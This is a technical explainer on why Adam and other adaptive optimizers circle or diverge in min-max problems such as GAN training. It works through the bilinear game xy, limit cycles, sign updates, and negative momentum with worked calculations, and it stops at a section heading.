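# Adam and other adaptive optimizers in min-max problems: why they fail and how they have been modified

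## Min-max problems and how Adam chooses its steps

In a min-max problem, also called a saddle-point problem, one set of variables, x, minimizes a function f(x, y) while another, y, maximizes it. This is usually described as a zero-sum game between a min player x and a max player y, since any change in f that helps one player hurts the other. Adam, the most widely used optimizer in deep learning, was developed for the simpler setting in which neural networks are normally trained, with one set of weights minimizing one loss.

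Min-max problems arise in machine learning mainly in three settings. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator with weights x, which turns random noise into images or other data, against a discriminator with weights y, which scores samples as real or generated. Adversarial training fits a classifier's weights x while y perturbs the inputs, within a small limit, to raise the loss as much as possible. In distributionally robust optimization, y puts more weight on the examples or groups where the model does worst, so x minimizes a worst-case loss instead of an average one.

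The ideal solution to a min-max problem is a saddle point, a pair (x⋆, y⋆) with f(x⋆, y) ≤ f(x⋆, y⋆) ≤ f(x, y⋆) for every x and y. Neither player can do better by moving alone. The origin is a saddle point of f = x² − y². Some problems have none because the result depends on which player moves first. An example is f = (x − y)² with both variables between 0 and 1. If the x player moves first, the y player can choose the farther endpoint and make the value at least 1/4, but if the y player moves first, the x player can match y and make the value 0.

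A stationary point only requires both players' gradients to be zero, which is a much weaker condition than being a saddle point. For f = −x² + y², the origin is stationary, yet each player is at its worst possible position. Researchers settle for stationary points because finding a saddle point is NP-hard when f has no special structure, as Liu, Mroueh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms in Generative Adversarial Nets*. A local Nash equilibrium, which satisfies the saddle inequalities only against nearby alternatives, is stronger than a stationary point but weaker than a saddle point.

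### From gradient descent ascent to Adam

The obvious method is gradient descent ascent (GDA). It computes both gradients at the current point, then steps x down and y up:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − h ∇ₓf(xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + h ∇ᵧf(xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

Here h is the step size. In an alternating version, the update to y uses the new xₜ instead of the old one. Zhang (2021) notes in *Differentiable Games* that people usually write GAN training code this way without mentioning it. If we stack the variables as z = (x, y) and the gradients as F(z) = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf), GDA is a step from z to z − hF(z).

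Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed their method for one function and one set of variables. It replaces the raw gradient with a ratio of two running averages, separately for each coordinate. Write gₜ for the gradient at step t. The first moment is an average of recent gradients, which smooths the direction:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ

The second moment does the same for squared gradients, and so records how large they have been, whatever their sign:

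vₜ = ρ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) gₜ²

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam therefore divides each by the weight it has gathered so far, a step known as bias correction:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − βᵗ), v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − ρᵗ)

And then comes the division that gives the method its character:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − h m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Kingma and Ba suggested h = 0.001, β = 0.9, ρ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε only prevents division by zero. The effective step size is h/√v̂ₜ.

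Bias correction changes Adam's early steps considerably. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) considers a constant gradient b, for which mₜ = (1 − βᵗ)b and vₜ = (1 − ρᵗ)b², and the correction recovers b and b² exactly. Without it, the default settings would give a first step of about 3.2h and a tenth step of about 6.5h, because v takes around a thousand steps to approach its full value, while m takes only a few dozen. For this reason, *Adam Simplified* (2025) treats the correction as a hidden step-size schedule, and finds no benefit from it when β and ρ are equal.

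Adam's first two steps on a small quadratic show the effect of the division. Let f(x) = ½ax², start at x = 1, and set h = 0.1 with the default β and ρ, ignoring ε. The first gradient is a, so m̂ = a and √v̂ = a, and the first step is exactly 0.1, to x = 0.9. The second gradient is 0.9a, which gives m̂ = 0.947a and √v̂ = 0.951a, and the step is 0.0996, to x = 0.8004. The gradient shrank by 10% between the two steps, but the step shrank by less than half a percent. The curvature a cancels in both steps, so Adam visits the same points whether a is 0.01 or 100. Plain gradient descent with the same h goes from 1 to 0.999 to 0.998 when a = 0.01, and from 1 to −9 to 81 when a = 100.

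AdaGrad and AMSGrad differ from Adam mostly in what they put under the square root. AdaGrad, which is older than Adam, uses the sum of all squared gradients so far and has no first moment. The sum can only grow, so the effective step size can only fall, sometimes until training stalls. Adam uses a running average that gives older gradients less and less weight, so its effective step size can rise again after a run of small gradients. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) proposed AMSGrad, which keeps Adam's running average but divides by the root of the largest value it has reached so far, so a single large gradient holds the effective step size down permanently.

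Reddi and colleagues' reason for this concerns minimization alone. Suppose a point is confined to the interval from −1 to 1, and the slope of its loss repeats the pattern C, −1, −1, where C is larger than 2. The slopes have a positive sum, so the best point is −1. Take C = 3, β = 0 and ρ = 1/10. Once the averages settle, Adam moves 1.05h to the left on the large slope, then 0.76h and 0.97h to the right on the small ones. The net drift is 0.68h to the right in every cycle, so Adam ends up at +1, the worst point. The large gradient increases the denominator of its own step, but its contribution to the average has mostly decayed by the time the small ones arrive. AMSGrad's denominator stays constant through the cycle, so the net drift is 0.35h to the left, toward the best point.

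Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended this failure to every β and ρ between 0 and 1, with slopes no larger than 3. They choose the losses after the settings. They also discuss work in which the losses are fixed first and Adam converges with suitable settings. These results have had little effect on Adam's popularity. The settings used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all fall in the range that the original counterexample covers, and Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad.

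The standard way to adapt Adam to min-max problems is Adam descent-ascent (Adam-DA), in which each player runs its own copy of Adam on its own gradient. The min player subtracts the resulting step from x, and the max player adds its step to y. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (Feng, Ou and Wang, 2026) uses this form, with ε inside the square root and β allowed to be negative. The two copies share no state, so each player's second moment is computed only from that player's own gradients.

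### What a falling loss measures

In minimization, dividing by √v̂ makes Adam robust to the scale of the loss and reduces tuning. Multiplying the loss by c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so the step doesn't change. A step in any coordinate is usually no longer than about h, which Kingma and Ba describe as setting a trust region, so a user who knows roughly how far the weights must move can guess a sensible value for h. (The exception is a gradient that has been zero for a long time and suddenly isn't, where the default settings allow a step of about 3.2h.) Gradient descent, by contrast, needs a step size below 2/a on the quadratic above, so the user must know the curvature. Yang, Li and He (2022), in *Nest Your Adaptive Algorithm for Parameter-Agnostic Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, call a method parameter-agnostic if the user can run it without knowing such constants. They distinguish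 this from "adaptive", which only means that past gradients set the step sizes, so an adaptive method may still require the user to know the constants.

In minimization, the loss also measures progress. If the gradient of f changes at a rate of at most L, a gradient descent step of size 1/L lowers f by at least the squared gradient norm divided by 2L. If f is bounded below, it can't keep falling by fixed amounts, so the gradients must eventually become small. Adam has no such guarantee for each step, but the loss curve still gives some indication of progress.

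The same curve tells a user very little in a min-max problem, because a drop in f can mean either that x has improved or that y has got worse. Descending on f in both variables easily fails, even though a stationary point of the game is a point where the whole gradient vanishes. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, explain that pushing y downhill can send f to minus infinity. Gradient descent has a potential function, a single quantity that its steps keep improving. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, connect GDA's tendency to cycle with the lack of such a function. Their results on the difficulty of finding GDA's resting points indicate that GDA in general has no potential function, whether f or anything else.

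The squared length of F(z) is zero exactly at the stationary points, so it can serve as a merit function, a single measure of progress to minimize. But such functions are usually nonconvex, so a descent method can stop at a point where the merit function is flat and the game's gradients are still far from zero. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem with a different merit function, but they need extra assumptions about f.

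### Four classes of problem

The results that can be proved about Adam-DA and competing methods depend on the shape of f, and so does the meaning of "converges". Below, δ is the target accuracy.

The easiest problems are convex-concave, where f curves upward or is flat in x for every y, and curves downward or is flat in y for every x. On a bounded domain, researchers measure progress on these problems by the duality gap of a candidate pair (x, y), which is the maximum of f over y with x held fixed, minus the minimum of f over x with y held fixed. A gap of zero means the pair is a saddle point. With decreasing step sizes, GDA brings the gap of its averaged iterates below δ in a number of steps of order 1/δ², a classical result recounted in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024). The last iterate may still circle or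 drift outward, so this result gives little assurance to someone who plans to use the final weights of a network.

Problems that meet the Minty condition come next. The condition requires some point z⋆ such that the inner product of F(z) with z − z⋆ is never negative, at any z in the domain. To see what this buys, expand the squared distance to z⋆ after one GDA step:

‖z − hF(z) − z⋆‖² = ‖z − z⋆‖² − 2h⟨F(z), z − z⋆⟩ + h²‖F(z)‖²

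Under the Minty condition, the middle term never increases the distance, but the last term does unless F(z) is zero, so plain GDA can still move away from the solution. Every convex-concave problem with a saddle point satisfies the condition, and so do some others. For example, with g(s) = s²/(1 + s²), the function g(x) − g(y) is neither convex in x nor concave in y, though its update direction has a component toward the origin at every other point.

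Convergence in this class normally means reaching a δ-stationary point, where the length of F(z) is at most δ. Such a point is not necessarily close to a solution. In the example just given, the point x = 10, y = 0 has a gradient of about 0.002, so it qualifies when δ = 0.01.

On an unconstrained domain, the Minty condition makes z⋆ a global saddle point, as Dong and colleagues note, which rules out many problems of practical interest. The condition is also hard to check. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether it holds is coNP-complete, so nobody expects an efficient test. The same paper gives an algorithm whose running time, when the condition holds, grows only with the dimension and the logarithm of 1/δ.

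The nonconvex-strongly-concave class makes no assumptions about the shape of f in x, but requires f to curve downward in y at a rate of at least μ for each x. This class and the Minty class overlap, but neither contains the other. The condition number κ is the smoothness constant of f, the fastest rate at which its gradient can change, divided by μ. Strong concavity gives the max player a single best response y⋆(x) to each x. Substituting it into f leaves an ordinary function to minimize, Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y), whose value should fall as the algorithm runs. GDA never computes Φ. The gradient of Φ is the x-gradient of f at the best response, but GDA uses the x-gradient at the current y. As Lin and colleagues stress, the current y may be too far from y⋆(x) for the step in x to go downhill on Φ.

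Convergence here means that the gradient of Φ has length at most δ or, in the version that Yang and colleagues use, that the x-gradient of f has length at most δ and y lies within δ of its best response. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026), which covers the wider class where f is merely concave in y, distinguishes stationarity of the value function Φ from stationarity of the game. With strong concavity the two are closely related. If y is unconstrained, the x-gradient of f then differs from the gradient of Φ by at most κ times the length of the y-gradient. Neither condition guarantees a local minimum of Φ, let alone a global one. In the worst case, the number of gradient evaluations must still grow as a power of 1/δ, because ordinary nonconvex minimization is a special case of this problem.

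The last class is the general one, where f is assumed only to be smooth. It includes GANs with neural networks on both sides. The target is again a δ-stationary point. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that any algorithm that learns about f only by querying its values and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in the dimension to find such a point. This holds even when 1/δ grows only polynomially with the dimension and the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries. Positive results for this class therefore need further assumptions or a weaker goal. Dong and colleagues add a regularity condition near the max player's stationary points, which brings the complexity back down to roughly 1/δ². Feng and colleagues instead study local convergence, meaning whether an algorithm that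 starts near a local equilibrium will settle there.

Even on the simple convex-concave problem f = xy, the joint update direction points around the solution rather than toward it, and Adam's division does not correct this. When y has to stay close to its best response to x, it must move fast enough relative to x, and running separate copies of Adam for x and y does not ensure that it will.

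## Adam on the game xy: why it circles the solution

On f(x, y) = xy, the min player's gradient is y and the max player's gradient is x, so each player's step depends only on the other player's position. The only saddle point is the origin. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses the game as the simplest continuous function with a saddle point. Goodfellow calls the equilibrium somewhat pathological because f is flat at the origin in each player's own variable, with no curvature to make either player settle there.

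The game xy also arises from a very small GAN. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses a generator that multiplies its noise by one weight and a discriminator that multiplies its input by another. Under the Wasserstein GAN loss, which compares the discriminator's average output on real and generated samples, the objective is the product of the two weights plus a term that changes only the location of the solution.

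### The GDA spiral

GDA on xy is two lines long:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − h yₜ₋₁

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + h xₜ₋₁

Square both lines and add them. The cross terms −2hxy and +2hxy cancel, which leaves

xₜ² + yₜ² = (1 + h²)(xₜ₋₁² + yₜ₋₁²)

So each step turns the point anticlockwise by arctan h and multiplies its distance from the origin by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the point turns 5.7 degrees per step and completes a revolution in about 63 steps. Its distance from the origin grows by 0.5% per step, which compounds to 37% per revolution and a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps.

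A smaller h only delays this. With h = 0.01, the distance grows by 5% in 1,000 steps but 148-fold in 100,000. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the solution forever at their starting distance. Varying h over time doesn't help either, since 1 + h² is never below 1. Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, found the same rotation between two parameters of a small GAN and concluded that no step-size schedule helps there either.

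The factor 1 + h² assumes that both players use the same step size. With separate step sizes hₓ and hᵧ, each update multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + hₓhᵧ, which can be less than 1 only if one step size is negative, so that one player steps in the wrong direction. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) gives a schedule with such negative steps and proves that it makes GDA converge on bilinear problems, provided the user knows bounds on how strongly the players are coupled.

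Alternating updates stop the players from drifting away with less computation, though the players still never reach the solution. These updates keep x² − hxy + y² exactly constant, so for h below 2 the point travels around an ellipse. With h = 0.1, the ellipse is about 5% longer than it is wide. Gidel and colleagues prove that the average of the players' positions approaches the origin at a rate of 1/t. With simultaneous updates, even the average diverges.

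### What Adam does to the rotation

McWilliams and Gemp (2019), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Adam on Cycles*, noted that nearly every major GAN used Adam or its close relative RMSProp, and that training with plain stochastic gradient descent often failed. Yet GAN builders rarely used Adam's default β = 0.9. BigGAN and StyleGAN used β = 0, while DCGAN and CycleGAN used 0.5, and the only stated reason was that these values had done best in a hyperparameter search. McWilliams and Gemp looked for an explanation in the game xy, where they separated the effect of the first moment from that of the second.

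Adam's first moment pushes the point away from the solution because it averages over past gradients. Suppose the point is moving anticlockwise around the solution on a circle of radius R. The current update direction is tangent to the circle at the point's current position. The update direction from a few steps ago was tangent at an earlier position, so if the point has since turned through an angle φ, that old direction now has an outward component of R sin φ. A gradient from further along the path would have an inward component instead, which is the idea behind extragradient.

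A first moment with parameter β lags the current gradient by β/(1 − β) steps on average, which is nine steps at β = 0.9. For small steps, this lag and GDA's own drift together make the outward growth (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as fast as it is without momentum. The factor is 3 at β = 0.5 and 19 at β = 0.9. Feng and colleagues find the same factor when they analyze Adam-DA close to an equilibrium.

The second moment can push the other way. Take β = 0 and suppose the point has just travelled from the positive x-axis to the 45-degree line. The max player's gradient is x, which was large along that arc, so its second moment is large and its step shrinks. The min player's gradient is y, which was small, so its step is amplified. If the averages cover exactly this arc with equal weights, the mean squares of y and x are 0.18R² and 0.82R². Dividing each gradient by the root of its mean square turns the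 update about 20 degrees inward from the tangent.

At 67.5 degrees the same 45-degree memory is centred on the diagonal. The two second moments are then equal, so the division does not change the step's direction, and the step drifts outward as in GDA. Over the rest of the quadrant y has been the larger coordinate, and the division turns the step outward. The division turns the step inward over a longer arc than it turns it outward, so it helps on balance, but only because the second moment lags behind the position by a suitable angle. McWilliams and Gemp conclude that the best memory is a fixed angle. Adam's memory is a fixed number of steps, which covers a larger angle as the path shrinks, so the best ρ falls as the players get closer to the solution.

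### The extreme case: both players follow signs

With β = ρ = 0 Adam has no memory. It divides each gradient by its own absolute value, so (ignoring ε) only the sign is left:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − h sign(yₜ₋₁)

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + h sign(xₜ₋₁)

This case also matters for other parameter settings. *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Ma, Wu and E, 2020) shows that as the step size h goes to zero with the decay rates β and ρ fixed, the updates of Adam and RMSProp approach ones that use only the sign of each gradient component. This happens because the gradients hardly change over the recent steps that dominate the averages.

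When x and y are both positive, each step lowers x by h and raises y by h, so |x| + |y| stays constant. The sum is also constant in the other three quadrants, because one coordinate always moves toward zero by h as the other moves away by h. The path therefore follows the sides of a diamond.

The sum |x| + |y| grows only at the corners of the diamond. Suppose x is about to cross zero from the right, at a distance a smaller than h. The step takes x from a to a − h, so |x| changes from a to h − a while |y| rises by h, and the sum gains 2(h − a). On the other side of the diamond, x crosses back from a − h to a, and the sum gains 2a. The two crossings of x together add 2h, whatever a is, and the two crossings of y add another 2h, so a full revolution adds exactly 4h.

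For example, with h = 0.1 and a starting point of (0.95, 0.05), the sum |x| + |y| starts at 1. After nine steps the point is at (0.05, 0.95) and the sum is still 1. The tenth step moves the point to (−0.05, 1.05) and raises the sum to 1.1. The next three quadrants take 11, 12 and 13 steps, so after 46 steps in total the point is at (1.35, 0.05) and the sum is 1.4.

Let s = |x| + |y|. A revolution takes about 4s/h steps and adds 4h to s, so s grows by about h²/s per step, and s² by about 2h². The squared distance from the origin is s² at the corners, where it also grows by about 2h² per step, and s²/2 halfway along a side, where it grows half as fast. Since these rates don't depend on s, the distance grows like the square root of the number of steps. The table compares this growth with GDA's for h = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, with the sign update's distance measured at the corners.

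| Steps | GDA | Sign update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10²¹ | 14 |

Near the solution, the sign update drifts outward slightly faster than GDA because it always moves each player by h, while GDA's steps shrink with the gradients. The two methods drift outward equally fast at a distance of about 1.4. Far from the solution, the sign update's fixed step length is a large advantage, and it explains much of why a GAN run with Adam might remain stable where one with plain gradient steps diverges.

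As with GDA, alternating updates remove the growth. If the update of y uses the sign of the new x, the increases in |x| + |y| at two corners cancel the decreases at the other two, and the sum returns to its old value after each revolution.

Memory bends the sides of the diamond. Feng and colleagues approximate Adam-DA by a differential equation in which time advances by h per step. Inserting f = xy, with a negligible ε and away from the axes, gives

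d(|x| + |y|)/dt = (h/2) K (1/|x| + 1/|y|), where K = (1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

When β = ρ = 0, K is zero and the sides of the path are straight, which agrees with the direct calculation. When β is larger than ρ, each side bends outward. When ρ is larger than β, as in nearly all practical settings, K is negative and each side bends inward. This inward bend can outweigh the gains at the corners.

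### The limit cycle

McWilliams and Gemp ran Adam for 100,000 iterations with a large ρ of 0.999 and values of β from 0 to 0.9, and it never reached the origin. The path settled into a limit cycle, a closed loop that it kept repeating. They took the final point's distance from the origin as the radius of the loop, and this radius grew with β.

A rough calculation explains both findings. Let β = 0 and let R be the radius of a nearly circular loop. Once the second moment's memory, about 1/(1 − ρ) steps, covers a good part of a revolution, both second moments stay close to R²/2. Adam then behaves like GDA with a step size of √2h/R, which adds 2h² to the squared distance per step. The second moments still fluctuate a little, and because they lag behind the position, the fluctuations produce a weak inward pull. For ρ close to 1, this pull removes about (1 − ρ)R²/4 from the squared distance per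 step. The two effects balance at

R = h √(8/(1 − ρ))

which is about 89h at ρ = 0.999. Inside this radius the outward drift wins, and outside it the inward pull wins, so the loop attracts the path from both sides.

Momentum multiplies the outward drift by (1 + β)/(1 − β), so it multiplies the radius R by the square root of that factor. With h = 0.001, the predicted radius is 0.09 at β = 0, 0.15 at β = 0.5 and 0.39 at β = 0.9. These figures are approximate, but the radius is exactly proportional to h as long as ε is negligible. Adam's steps don't depend on the scale of the gradients, so multiplying both h and the starting point by 10 gives the same path, ten times as large.

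When h is large, the loop can be much farther from the solution than the starting point is. Optax's tutorial *Optimistic Gradient Descent in a Bilinear Min-Max Problem*, which has short runnable code, starts several optimizers at (1, 1) and runs them for 10,000 steps. It uses h = 0.05 for Adam, with Nesterov momentum, but the momentum variant changes the estimate only slightly. With β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the formula gives a loop of radius close to 20, so such a run should move away from the solution before it settles into the loop.

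Feng and colleagues prove that Adam-DA diverges on bilinear games for every choice of β, ρ, ε and h. Their result is local, so it is consistent with a bounded loop. Very close to the origin, the gradients are much smaller than √ε (in their version ε is inside the square root), so Adam divides by a constant and becomes GDA, with momentum if β isn't zero. The point must therefore leave the neighbourhood of the solution, but it can still end up on a loop further out.

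McWilliams and Gemp then set β = 0, the best value in the first experiment, and varied ρ. At ρ = 0 the path had the straight sides of the sign update. As ρ increased, the final distance fell until ρ reached about 0.642 and then rose sharply, and at 0.999 the limit cycle appeared. A ρ of 0.642 corresponds to a memory of about three steps, far below the default of about a thousand, which fits the argument that a small orbit needs a short memory. Such a short memory would be hard to recommend for a real network, because three minibatches give a very noisy estimate of the squared gradient.

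### Noise, and the step to real GANs

The game so far has exact gradients, whereas GAN training estimates them from minibatches. With noisy estimates, a positive β has the benefit of averaging over past gradients, which filters out some of the noise. McWilliams and Gemp added noise to the gradients of xy and averaged the final distance over 1,000 trials. Noise made the result less sensitive to β, but lower values were still best. They point to BigGAN as a practical parallel. It used β = 0 with minibatches of 2,048 images, where 64 is more typical, so it had much less noise to filter.

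Adam also failed to converge on a bilinear game with noisy gradients. In *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax*, Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues (2020) built a game with 100 variables per player as an average of 100 terms. Each term couples only one pair of variables, so a minibatch of one term leaves out most of the game. They ran five methods with minibatches of 1, 16 and 64 terms, and only two converged, a version of extragradient that reduces the noise and their own method, Lookahead-minmax. Lookahead-minmax runs GDA for several steps and then moves both players part of the way back toward where they started. On a circular path, the straight line between two points lies inside the circle, so this step brings the players closer to the solution.

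To test on real images, McWilliams and Gemp trained DCGAN, a convolutional GAN, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They compared β = 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 at two batch sizes, averaging each result over five random initialisations, and lowered ρ from 0.999 to 0.9 during training. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's representations of generated and real images; lower is better.

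At a batch size of 128, values of β between 0.5 and 0.7 gave lower FID than 0.4 or 0.8. At a batch size of 64, where the gradients are noisier, 0.8 was also among the best. This is consistent with the idea that more noise justifies more averaging. But β = 0.1 did poorly at both batch sizes, and only slightly better at the larger one, whereas on xy the lowest β was best even with noise. Lowering ρ during training, which should help according to the shrinking-orbit argument, made no noticeable difference.

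So the toy game predicts that β should be below Adam's default of 0.9 and should be larger when there is more noise, but it doesn't predict the best value. It lacks two features of the DCGAN runs that plausibly matter. Each network's loss has curvature in its own weights, so part of the training is ordinary minimization, where momentum is useful. The runs also used Goodfellow's modified loss, which gives the generator its own objective. As Gidel and colleagues note, this makes the game non-zero-sum, so DCGAN training with this loss is not strictly a min-max problem.

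The poor result at β = 0.1 doesn't hold in every study either. Feng and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10, varying β while keeping ρ fixed at 0.9. Smaller values of β gave better image scores. The two studies used different losses, network designs and schedules for ρ, so we can't tell which of these differences made a small β harmful in one and helpful in the other.

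## Momentum in zero-sum games: why low or negative values work better

On the game xy, momentum multiplies the outward drift by (1 + β)/(1 − β), and this factor also applies when β is negative. At β = −0.5 it equals 1/3, so the players drift away from the solution a third as fast as without momentum. The first moment is then mₜ = 1.5gₜ − 0.5mₜ₋₁, which gives extra weight to the newest gradient and subtracts part of the earlier ones. This puts the update about a third of a step ahead of the current gradient, whereas a positive β makes it lag behind.

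Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues proposed negative momentum in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018), after noticing that the values of β used in GAN papers had shrunk over the years. They compare it to friction that damps an oscillation. How much it helps depends on how much of a game is rotation, and Feng and colleagues worked out this dependence for Adam-DA.

### Curvature and rotation near an equilibrium

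Take f = 0.2x² + xy − 0.2y², which gives each player in the game xy a little curvature of its own. The origin is still the saddle point. GDA moves x in the direction −0.4x − y and y in the direction x − 0.4y, so a matrix turns the players' position into their direction of movement. With a semicolon between rows, it is

J = [−0.4, −1; 1, −0.4]

This is the Jacobian of the update direction. Any smooth f has such a matrix at an equilibrium, because the gradients nearby are almost proportional to the displacement. Its entries are second derivatives of f:

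J = [−fₓₓ, −fₓᵧ; fᵧₓ, fᵧᵧ]

The diagonal entries describe each player's curvature in its own variables. With only these entries, the players would be solving two separate problems. The off-diagonal entries describe the interaction, and they have opposite signs because one player minimizes what the other maximizes. The interaction alone pushes the point at right angles to its displacement from the equilibrium, so the point moves around the equilibrium without getting closer.

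The real part of each eigenvalue of J is a rate of growth or shrinkage, and the imaginary part is a speed of rotation. The example has eigenvalues −0.4 ± i. With infinitely small steps, the point turns by one radian per unit of time while its distance shrinks at a rate of 0.4, so a full revolution leaves it at about 8% of its starting distance. The eigenvalues of xy are ±i, so the point rotates without its distance shrinking.

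The outward drift comes from taking steps of finite size. In the example, a GDA step of size s multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 0.8s + 1.16s². The middle term comes from the curvature, and the last term comes from moving in a straight line. The factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks, only when s is less than 0.69.

Curvature for one player can be enough for convergence. The game 0.2x² + xy has no curvature in y, yet its eigenvalues, about −0.2 ± 0.98i, have negative real parts because the rotation keeps turning displacement in y into displacement in x, which the curvature can reduce. Feng and colleagues therefore assume only that no direction of pure rotation is entirely without curvature. For almost every interaction matrix, this holds as long as there is some curvature, but it fails on bilinear games, which have none.

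### The largest step size that converges

ε dominates the denominator of Adam's update close enough to an equilibrium. In Feng and colleagues' version, which puts ε inside the square root, Adam-DA becomes GDA with momentum and a step size of h/√ε. The second-moment parameter ρ drops out because any error in the second moment is multiplied by ρ at each step and has no first-order effect on x or y.

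Write each eigenvalue of J as −a ± bi, with a positive. Feng and colleagues prove that Adam-DA converges locally, at an exponential rate, if and only if every eigenvalue satisfies

h < 2√ε (1 − β²) a / [(1 − β)² a² + (1 + β)² b²]

(The paper writes the denominator as (1 + β²)(a² + b²) + 2β(b² − a²), which is the same quantity.) In the denominator, momentum weights the curvature by (1 − β)² and the rotation by (1 + β)². If there is no rotation, the limit simplifies to (2√ε/a) × (1 + β)/(1 − β), which grows with β. If rotation dominates, the limit is close to (2√ε a/b²) × (1 − β)/(1 + β), which shrinks as β grows. The formula therefore covers both the usual advice to use large momentum in minimization and the opposite advice for games.

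The table compares the example game with the minimization of x² + y². It gives the largest stable h as a multiple of √ε.

| β | Game 0.2x² + xy − 0.2y² | Minimizing x² + y² |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.042 | 19 |

Lowering β from 0.9 to 0 allows a step 16 times as large in the game. Lowering it further to −0.5 adds only another 43%, and at −0.9 most of the gain is gone. For a single pair of eigenvalues, the step limit is highest at β = (a − b)/(a + b), which is −3/7 here, and equals √ε/b at that value.

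Feng and colleagues ran both problems numerically and found the same reversal. (Their appendix prints the game's last term as +0.2y², which must be a misprint, since the eigenvalues would then be purely imaginary and no step size would converge.) They also derived a limit on h from their differential equation for Adam-DA, but it is too high when β is negative. At β = −0.5 the limit for this game is 2.86√ε, nearly three times the true value, and it keeps rising as β approaches −1. They acknowledge that the equation matches the algorithm poorly for very low β.

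### Why the usual settings fall outside the limit

The limit on h is tiny at ordinary values of ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸ inside the root, √ε is 10⁻⁴, and h in the example game can be at most about 10⁻⁴ at β = −0.5 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.9. Feng and colleagues trained their GANs with h = 2 × 10⁻⁴, and Adam's default is five times larger than that. PyTorch adds ε after taking the root, as in Kingma and Ba's original formula. The same analysis then applies with ε in place of √ε, which makes every limit 10,000 times smaller.

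These figures assume eigenvalues of about 1. Scaling the loss down raises the limits in proportion, even though Adam is otherwise insensitive to the scale of the loss. Raising ε also helps, as Feng and colleagues confirmed in simulations, but a large ε makes Adam behave like GDA with momentum and removes most of its adaptivity.

So Adam-DA with standard settings should not converge exactly, even on a game with helpful curvature, but it can come close. Away from the equilibrium, √v̂ is much larger than √ε, so the effective step size is about h/√v̂. Comparing this with the stability limit gives a rough estimate of how close the players get. Suppose ρ is close to 1 and the players have settled on a circle of radius R around the solution of the example game. Each player's root-mean-square gradient is then about 0.76R, so the effective step size is h/(0.76R). It equals the stability limit when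 R is about 31h for β = 0.9, 1.9h for β = 0 and 1.3h for β = −0.5. The players move inward from a larger circle, where the effective step size is below the limit, and outward from a smaller one.

A lower β matters even when ε is negligible, because it lets the players circle closer to the solution. As in the step-size table, most of the improvement comes from lowering β to zero. The estimate applies only once the second moments have settled. With ρ = 0.999 they adjust over about a thousand steps, and the players' distance from the solution can vary widely in the meantime.

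### Bilinear games and the order of updates

A bilinear game has a = 0, so the upper limit on h is zero. Feng and colleagues' divergence result for bilinear games is a corollary of this. Like the step-size limit, the divergence result applies only near the solution, so it doesn't rule out the limit cycles on xy.

The corollary also depends on both players computing their gradients at the same point. Gidel and colleagues had already proved that, for plain gradient steps with momentum, simultaneous updates diverge on bilinear games for β between −1/16 and 1, and their numerical calculations extend this to lower values. With alternating updates, where y responds to the new x, the players converge exponentially if x uses β = −1/2, y uses no momentum and the step size is small enough.

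For xy with h = 0.1, for instance, these alternating updates shrink the distance from the solution by about 0.11% per step, which brings it to a third of its starting value after 1,000 steps. Without momentum, alternating updates keep the players on a closed orbit, so even a weak inward pull makes them converge.

Close to the solution, Adam-DA becomes gradient steps with momentum, so this result carries over. An alternating version with β = −1/2 for x and β = 0 for y converges locally on xy if h is small enough compared with √ε. This exception is narrow because √ε is usually small, but the corollary doesn't cover alternating updates, which most GAN code uses.

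### How fast negative momentum can be

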